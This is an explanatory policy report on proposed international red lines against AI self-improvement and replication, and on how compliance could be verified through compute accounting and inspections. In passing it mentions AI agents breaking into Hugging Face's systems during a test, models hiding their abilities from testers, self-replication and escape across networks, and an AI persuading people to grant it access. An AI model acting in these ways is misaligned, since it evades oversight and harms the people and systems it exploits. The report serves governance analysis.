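# International red lines on AI self-improvement and how compliance could be verified

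## What self-improving AI is and what verification means

AI self-improvement means an AI system doing the work that makes itself or its successor more capable. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and UN officials have asked governments to forbid or limit AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human control. Many of them call this limit a red line, which AI systems or their developers must never cross, whatever the benefit. Governments that agreed on a red line would still need verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreed rule. Arms-control inspectors have done this for decades, mostly with materials and weapons that are easier to count than software.

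### How developers build a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models and the programs around them. A model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine its output for any input. Developers set the weights in two stages. In pretraining, they start with random weights and run enormous amounts of text through the model. After each batch, a training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the model gets better at predicting the next word. Post-training is further training of an existing model, and it usually costs far less than pretraining. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or set it tasks, score its attempts and shift the weights towards whatever scored well.

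The finished model only turns input into output. Engineers make it an agent by wrapping it in ordinary software that gives it a goal, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and repeats the cycle, for hours if necessary.

An AI system could improve any of these parts. It could change the weights by running a new round of post-training. It could rewrite the training code so that the same run costs less, or produce better data, for instance by inventing practice problems whose answers a program can check. It could also edit the agent software, adding tools or a better way of keeping notes. Such an edit leaves the weights unchanged and may be only a few hundred lines of text. "Self-improvement" therefore covers everything from months of work in a large data centre to an edit on a laptop, which makes it hard to forbid with a single rule.

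AI's ability to speed up training code can be measured. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* describes a test that staff repeat at every release of its Claude models. They give the new model code that trains a small AI model and ask it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading these results as a speed-up of real training, because the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

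### Copying, modifying and building a successor

Red-line proposals often run together three acts that differ in what they require and in the traces they leave.

Autonomous replication is when an AI system makes a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. Companies make thousands of copies of their models every day to serve customers, but these don't count because people arrange the copying. Replication requires access to the model's weights, suitable hardware and the skill to set everything up. It involves no training, and the copy is no more capable than the original. The worry is that nobody could then switch the system off, because nobody would know where all the copies are.

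Self-improvement includes both self-modification and building a successor. A system that modifies itself changes its own agent software or weights and continues running in altered form. A system that builds a successor produces a new model, perhaps with a different design and from fresh pretraining, and may itself keep running unchanged. Neither requires the system to leave the facility where it runs.

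Gordon Goldstein blurs these acts in his Council on Foreign Relations article about Anthropic's report, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. He explains recursive self-improvement as AI gaining the ability to "perfect and propagate itself", possibly escaping across the internet to other networks. Anthropic had defined it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor. Goldstein also took the 52-fold result to mean that Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster, but the code in the test trained a separate, small model. A treaty drafted this loosely would leave inspectors unsure whether to look for escaped copies of an AI on other networks or for training runs in data centres.

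### The recursive loop, and why it is still open

The idea that such improvement might lead to further improvement goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that outdoes any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", which could then design better ones again. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. This process, in which each improved system does the next round of improving, is now called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

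Good's conclusion requires both a machine that can improve machines and gains that hold up from round to round. If the first round adds ten points on some scale of capability and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twenty points. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, allows for this outcome, in which RSI fizzles out and leaves somewhat better AI of the same general kind.

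The loop must also close, and here the distinction between RSI and automated AI research matters. Automated AI research is AI systems carrying out the research and engineering that produce better AI, with or without human direction. As long as people have to choose the problems and judge the results, their pace limits the whole. Computer engineers know the arithmetic as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

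1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If nine tenths of the work runs ten times faster, the total speed-up is about 5.3 times. Even if that nine tenths took no time, the remaining tenth would limit the total speed-up to ten times. Anthropic has seen this kind of limit in practice, as human review of code became a new bottleneck when Claude wrote more code. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read what their agents produced.

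It is uncertain how long people will keep the remaining share. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, asked models for the next step, and had another copy of Claude judge the answers. The best model's suggestion beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This comparison favors the models because the researcher had erred in every case. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models still seem to have worse judgement than the researchers, though they are improving on the moments where researchers went wrong.

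The self-improvement loop can also close while people still take part in it. Conitzer recounts that a working group at an event in October 2026 tried to list conditions for going ahead with RSI and soon found that its members meant different things by the term. It is unclear whether a process counts as RSI if people still do some steps, or if the AI does everything except obtain hardware and get approval for its proposals. A person who approves steps they no longer understand, because the AI argues that the steps are safe, is still part of the process but does not control it. An outside verifier would have trouble telling that person from a real supervisor.

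### How far automation has gone

Outsiders learn about AI research inside the leading companies largely from the companies themselves. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task. The rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise may not reflect greater ability alone.

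As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Lines of code are a poor proxy for research, and in September Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a broader index. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and graded them on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August Claude "led" about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, meaning that it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was fully autonomous. The grader was a Claude model, which would be a weakness if a legal limit ever depended on the number.

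One experiment shows how close some of this work already comes to a self-improvement loop. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

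Outsiders have closely examined AI's effect on the pace of AI development only once, when METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR had access to internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

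### Compute and open weights

A verifier who cannot see research happening can still look for the machines that it runs on. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that developers use to train a model. Take a chip that can perform about 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose it achieves 40% of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

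10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations per day.

At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about 29 days. By the same arithmetic, an inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they ran can calculate the maximum amount of training that could have taken place there.

The ceiling limits operations, not capability. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lets each operation achieve more over time, and automated research may speed up this progress. As an ordinary user with few resources, Conitzer got an AI system to train a small language model from a single prompt. The resulting model was poor, largely because of its limited scale. But Conitzer points out that an AI able to find a few key algorithmic improvements might train a model more powerful than itself. How much compute self-improvement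 needs is therefore a separate question.

Open weights add a further complication because no one can recall them once they are released. Many companies keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch how people use a model and withdraw it. Others publish the weights for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model. The downloaded copies have no link back to the developer. They remain after the original page is taken down, and any holder can post them again. A stricter licence restrains only those who choose to follow it. Holders can also post-train the model as they please without paying for the pretraining.

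### Declaration, access and search

Nuclear safeguards show what verification involves. In May 1992 North Korea gave the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, a declaration of its nuclear material and plants. It listed about 90 grams of plutonium, which the government said it had separated from reactor fuel on one occasion, in 1990. The agency's inspectors used their right of access to visit the plants and take samples. The mix of isotopes indicated several rounds of separation, and so probably more plutonium than the government had declared. The agency also had to look for anything missing from the declaration. Satellite pictures showed two apparent waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and in February 1993 the agency asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors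 could not determine how much plutonium existed, but within a year other governments had good reason to distrust the declaration.

For AI, inspectors would account for chip time instead of plutonium. A party would declare how it was using its chips, and inspectors would check that the declared work explained all the chip time available at a site, which is called compute accounting. They would also have to look for undeclared use, whether hidden inside a known data centre or at an unreported site. In these terms, the companies' figures on their own automation are declarations, and METR's visit was a limited form of access in which the inspected party could redact the findings. Anthropic has said it plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations.

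The nuclear analogy is weakest at the sampling stage. Plutonium has few uses, and its isotopes show how it was made, but the same chip can train a forbidden successor and answer customers' questions an hour later. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, is much harder for AI than for other technologies.

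## What the red-line statements say and what governments have signed

No treaty limits AI self-improvement, so inspectors currently have no rule to check compliance against. So far there are only statements, none of which binds a state. Statements by scientists and campaigners often name self-improvement explicitly, but the two texts that groups of governments signed in autumn 2026 leave it out.

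### Beijing, Venice and Shanghai

Much of the later wording comes from a meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, brought together Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award for computer science, along with other scientists and governance scholars. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five red lines. Under the heading "Autonomous Replication or Improvement", the scientists wrote that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself" unless people explicitly approve and give their "assistance". They added that this covers both exact copies and new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so the red line applies to replication, self-modification and building a successor.

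The words "be able to" forbid an ability even if a system never uses it, so the sentence is hard to turn into a rule. The scientists still allowed automated AI research, as long as people approve it and take part.

Their other four red lines concern power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception. The deception red line forbids AI systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about how likely or able they are to cross the other lines. This matters for verification because a test for self-improvement would be of little use if the model could hide its ability from the tester.

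To enforce the red lines, the scientists wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. The audit would examine a country's regulations, which is much easier than examining its data centres. Developers would have to show by tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the red lines.

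The signatories spoke only for themselves and could not commit anyone else. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, among those who signed in both Beijing and Venice. The organisers report in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented their proposal on the second day in Beijing, but this commits the Chinese government to very little.

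The group met again in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024 to work out how to enforce the red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) covers self-improvement only by reference to earlier red lines, without repeating the sentence on it. Developers would have to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. The statement also proposes early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, developers would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training.

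The Venice text also has the most detailed passage on verification in any of these statements. The scientists asked states, philanthropists and companies to fund research into methods that would let a government check a developer's test results. The same methods might later let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The scientists had in mind independent audits, software that keeps records for auditors, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They described most of this as something research might one day make possible.

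Zhang, who helped convene the Venice meeting, said many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as references for their policies. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes the remark but does not name any policy that resulted.

A further dialogue took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises it as a meeting about misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design, according to *World AI Conference Recap*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China. The same issue reports that Zheng Nanning, a Chinese AI expert who had briefed China's Politburo in April, warned that recursive self-improvement could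 lead to a loss of control over AI.

### The Global Call and its deadline

The campaign for red lines reached a much wider public on 22 September 2025, when the journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. Three non-profit and academic groups organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. It launched with more than 200 individual signatories and 70 organisations, according to *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025). The campaign now counts over 300 individuals and 90 organisations. The signatories include former presidents of Ireland and Colombia and a former prime minister of Italy, but nobody signed on behalf of a government.

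The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The call itself does not specify any red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out at the time. Self-improvement appears only in the Q&A on the campaign's website, which gives as one example a ban on AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

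Unlike the Beijing sentence, that example includes the word "significantly", which exempts small changes, though nobody has said how small. The organisers also dropped "assistance", so a person's permission would be enough even if the AI did all the work. They state that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. Signing the call therefore does not necessarily mean endorsing any limit on self-improvement.

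According to the website, any treaty should have a list of prohibitions, verification that auditors can carry out, and an independent oversight body, perhaps modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The organisers also cite earlier treaties to show that rivals can agree. Critics have objected to one of these, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, because it has no verification measures and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Some Soviet biologists later recalled hints from intelligence officers that the Americans were probably cheating too. The organisers replied that they knew this history and had included enforcement and verification in the call because of it.

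A better precedent on the same page is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. Those weapons had all been declared, so the figure doesn't measure how well inspectors find undeclared ones.

Other critics, most of them sympathetic to the campaign, complained that it avoided naming superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in almost everything. They thought a line on superintelligence was the most important one to draw, and feared that leaving it out would make the subject look unserious. One organiser answered that the examples include self-improvement because governments also need a line for the systems that come before superintelligence. The organisers had left out the word "extinction" because most of the former heads of state and the organisations would not have signed a statement that used it. They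 found that "losing meaningful human control" was more concrete for policymakers and covered the step before most of the worst outcomes.

The answer is reasonable as a way to build a coalition. Its value as a safeguard depends on whether superintelligence requires self-improvement. If human researchers could build superintelligence without it, but more slowly, a ban on self-improvement would delay superintelligence without resolving the critics' main concern.

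Several senior employees of AI companies signed the Global Call personally, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Ian Goodfellow of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's security chief Jason Clinton. The chief executives of those companies did not sign. The Chinese model developer Z.ai is one of the few AI companies that signed in its own name.

The campaign's deadline is 31 December 2026. Its organisers suggested meeting it with either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by ministers that opens talks on a binding treaty. The texts that governments signed in autumn 2026 do neither.

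### Appeals from company staff and the UN rights chief

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but the letter proposes no limit. It covers "automated AI development", which is broader than RSI because it includes research that people still direct. One of the signatories' main worries was the combination of RSI with misalignment, since a system with the wrong aims could pass them on to the successor it trains.

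On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, went further by asking the countries that host AI development, and those in its supply chains, to agree on what the technology should never be allowed to do (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The supply-chain countries matter for verification because only a few of them make the most advanced chips.

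A week later Türk sent an open letter to states and AI developers, warning that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change" (quoted in The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI*, 2026). Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wanted host countries to make companies report serious incidents, verify what AI systems can do, and require human rights checks. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) adds that Türk wanted the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition between them would not weaken the rules.

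In the letter, Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until research has made it safe, according to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*. Mark Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group that wants RSI stopped. Neither of the news reports mentions this request, so it was probably a small part of a letter mainly about human rights. The High Commissioner cannot oblige states or companies to comply.

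### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, leaders of 20 states and the European Commission published a joint statement initiated by Norway and Finland. The same day, a UN scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". Over the summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the signatories, who include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement remains open to other countries.

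The leaders wrote that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They did not mention self-improvement, replication or red lines. They want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Testing before deployment is poorly suited to self-improvement because a company can spend months using an unreleased model to build the next one.

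The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. This is the clearest support for verification that any group of governments has given, but it is tentative, because the leaders only asked states to explore the idea and named no thresholds. A later agreement could define a threshold for automated AI research without contradicting the text.

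France did not join, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted, although President Macron argued for stronger controls at the UN that week. On 22 September, US President Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*.

The companies were more open to the idea than the White House was. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and asked for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. Brakel reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also proposed that on-site inspectors test the safety of their systems.

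### The civil-society statement on RSI

Campaigners answered the Call for Control within three days with the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which AI Safety Connect wrote with CeSIA and The Future Society. It asks governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely", and is the only one of these texts with such a limit as its main demand. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, including the Future of Life Institute and FAR.AI, the research group behind IDAIS. No government or major AI developer had signed.

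The signatories argue that governments should use AI companies' existing limits as the basis for "a common, independently verified threshold". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. Several now have internal policies of this kind, some of which cover AI that speeds up AI research. According to the statement, the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". The statement does not propose a figure for the common threshold or explain how much automation counts as RSI.

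Its demands on access are more concrete. Auditors should choose the scope of their own tests and investigations, and companies should not be able to stop them from publishing. Developers would have to satisfy an independent authority that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally, which testing before deployment can miss. The campaigners also asked states to start negotiating immediately on international thresholds and an authority able to verify them.

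The Future of Life Institute signed this statement and wants further measures. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, called on every country to halt the development of RSI, license AI systems before they are built, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Brakel also demanded public investment in hardware verification, in the hope of a later agreement that includes both China and the United States. Someone has to develop this technology before rivals will rely on it.

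### The Paris Call

Governments and companies first signed a text together on 9 November 2026, in Paris. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch version lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Five of them had already joined the Call for Control. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

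The Paris text does not name self-improvement either. The nearest passage concerns risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models "including during training and internal use", which would matter for self-improvement because that is where an AI system would be building its successor. The promise covers only operations within the developer's control, so it excludes copies of open weights that others have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk that people with such copies will remove the safeguards, and say it should be addressed while keeping the benefits of open models.

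On verification, developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing arrangements. A company that already gives evaluators access on its own terms could sign without changing its practices. The signatories also commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has no effect where no such standards exist.

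*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports CeSIA's verdict that the Paris Call lacks teeth. The text supports that verdict, since it sets no penalties and creates no inspectorate. The signatories committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether to set up a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents. The declaration was meant to lay foundations, though, and regulators can build on it. Nine companies have now accepted in writing that they should be able to stop a model during internal use, and any of the nine governments could make that a legal duty at home. Until one does, CeSIA's criticism is stronger than the case for the declaration.

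### Washington, Shenzhen and Manchester

The United States has preferred its own arrangements with companies. On 29 September, a week after rejecting an international scheme, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

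None of these measures is a limit on self-improvement. They could still help a verifier, since an auditor inside a company is well placed to see how much of its research AI is doing. The weakness is that the companies will hire the auditors themselves, whereas the September campaigners wanted auditors who set their own scope and publish their findings.

Trump and President Xi Jinping of China discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders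 agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). The two sides have published no common wording against which a verifier could check compliance. After an earlier summit in September, Washington had announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

The newest proposal comes from Britain. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction, which is close to the Beijing red line. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is still a plan, and its announced themes do not include a limit on self-improvement. The G20 would at least bring in the United States and China,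 which are missing from both of the autumn's joint texts.

### Where the US, China, Google and Meta stand

| Text | Names self-improvement? | United States and China | Google and Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Scientists from both countries took part; neither government signed | Not signatories |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | By reference to Beijing | As for Beijing | Not signatories |
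| Global Call, September 2025 | Only in the website's examples | Neither government signed; several Chinese institutes did | Some Google staff signed personally; neither company did |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | Neither signed | For governments only |
| Statement on RSI, September 2026 | Yes | Neither signed | Neither signed |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Not in the measures announced | A US arrangement; China has no part in it | Both have agreed to its measures |
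| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Neither signed | Neither signed |
| Trump–Xi talks, November 2026 | No joint text | Both took part | Not involved |

Google and Meta have accepted commitments to the US government but have not joined the Paris Call. In September, however, executives at Google, OpenAI and xAI supported a proposal for a slower pace from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The US objection predates the current statements. When the Global Call appeared in 2025, Transformer wrote that it was unlikely to change much, largely because of the US government. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had complained that too many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or were influenced by Chinese companies. The plan supported cooperation among like-minded countries, which leaves out China, the rival whose compliance the US would most want to verify.

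China's leaders talk about control far more readily. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects their statements. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. One statement calls for humanity to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework on AI governance "as soon as possible". That month Beijing published an action plan for such a framework and proposed a new organisation for AI cooperation, although the newsletter on the Shanghai conference described the details as vague.

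China has also been hosting governments at its own meetings. Xi opened the July 2026 meeting in Shanghai, and Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) lists the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand among the guests. Kazakhstan's president signed the Call for Control two months later, so governments can evidently take part in both efforts. The Chinese commitments remain general. They include a promise to keep AI under human control but don't specify which training runs an inspector should look for.

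### The charge of regulatory capture

The most specific limit on self-improvement so far has come from a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a US law that would put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour, usually to keep out competitors.

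The accusation has some merit. Large companies can afford evaluators and legal departments that a small rival cannot. Support from the other leading laboratories for Amodei's earlier proposal does not disprove the accusation, since they would all gain from a closed market. The waiting period fits the accusation less well, because it would most hurt whichever company has the strongest model and would give the others time to catch up.

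Opponents of RSI distrust Anthropic because they think its lobbying has made the rules too weak, whereas Sacks fears that the company's rules would be too heavy for its rivals. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories want to curb the company's political influence. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. The institute contrasts Amodei's warning that RSI should be pursued "very carefully, if at all" with the company's practice of handing ever more AI development to AI. It thinks Anthropic should stop, and should push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too.

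Türk welcomed Amodei's first proposal but insisted that governments must still regulate. Independent measurement would partly address both complaints, because a company cannot easily bend a rule when someone else judges its compliance. It matters just as much who sets the threshold. Under the September statement, governments would start from the companies' own limits, which the companies can change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic removed key tripwires for RSI from its safety policy in 2026. Later that year, the company told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet the policy's remaining definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

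## Turning the red line into a rule that can be checked

Of all these texts, the Beijing statement has the most direct wording on self-improvement, so a treaty drafter would probably start there. In it, IDAIS said that an AI system must not "be able to copy or improve itself" without "explicit human approval and assistance". An inspector would first have to know what counts as an improvement, which system "itself" refers to, how much one approval covers, and whether a system breaks the rule by having the ability or only by using it.

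### What the Beijing sentence leaves open

The word "improve" sets no minimum, so it covers both an agent that fixes a bug in its own note-taking and one that doubles its skill at research. It also doesn't specify how to measure improvement. Post-training that makes a model better at mathematics can make it worse at something else, and its developer could call the result an improvement or a trade-off. An improvement might also lower the cost of running a model without changing its abilities. If new code halves that cost, the developer can run twice as many copies on the same chips, which may speed up research more than a slightly cleverer model would.

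The scientists partly settled the meaning of "itself" by adding that the red line includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities". Otherwise a developer could argue that a successor with new weights is a different system. But the addition compares a new system only with the one that created it, so a small model that trains a slightly better one crosses the line even if both are years behind the best. One of the most capable models could produce hundreds of clearly weaker ones without crossing it, although each might far outperform the small model's successor.

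It is also hard to say where one AI system ends. Companies run many copies of a model inside software that people wrote, and a program or another model grades the results. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and cites a technical paper's argument that any self-improvement loop relies on some automatic signal in place of a person's judgement. An inspector can therefore check where the score comes from. In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents designed every test, but people had written the scoring rule. If the agents had written that too, they would also have decided what counted as better.

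"Approval" is hard to apply at the speed agents work. Suppose an agent launches 1,000 short training runs overnight. Spending five minutes on each would take a person 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Companies therefore approve projects rather than individual runs. An OpenAI employee said that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments under human direction (Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*). The rule could be read loosely, so that this direction counts as both approval and assistance, or strictly, so that the company needs a separate approval for every run.

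A treaty could take a middle course by limiting what each approval covers. Each approval would specify the model the agent may change, the chip time it may use and the date permission ends. One approval could reasonably cover a thousand runs that each try a different setting on the same starting model, but it should not cover a thousand runs that each build on the one before, because by the 500th run the agent is changing a model that nobody has examined.

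The words "be able to" make the ability itself a breach. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out the steps needed to copy themselves. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, but the institute had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. If the ability is the breach, developers were already well on the way to crossing the copying half of the Beijing line in 2025, though nobody had seen a model do anything that would have broken a rule against only the act of copying.

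A ban on the ability would let inspectors intervene before any harm, but it would also outlaw models that millions of people use for ordinary programming, which takes much of the same skill. A ban on the act would allow those models, but inspectors might learn of a breach only once the copy or successor exists. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by members of its council on the future of AI, focuses on acts and defines unacceptable behaviours as actions that AI systems must not take, even at a person's request. That is stricter than the Beijing line, which allows the act if people approve it.

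A drafter could also define ability as skill plus access, so that a skilled model breaches the rule only if it can reach the weights and chips it would need. Inspectors can check access permissions more easily than skill. But permissions don't always keep a model out, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems showed, and a strong enough model might also persuade a person to grant it access.

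### Requiring human approval

The rule closest to the Beijing text would bar AI systems from changing a model's weights, rewriting their own software or training a new model unless a named person has approved the job. An inspector would take the list of jobs from a data centre's scheduling software and check that each has an approval dated before it began. Missing approvals are easy to find if the list is complete.

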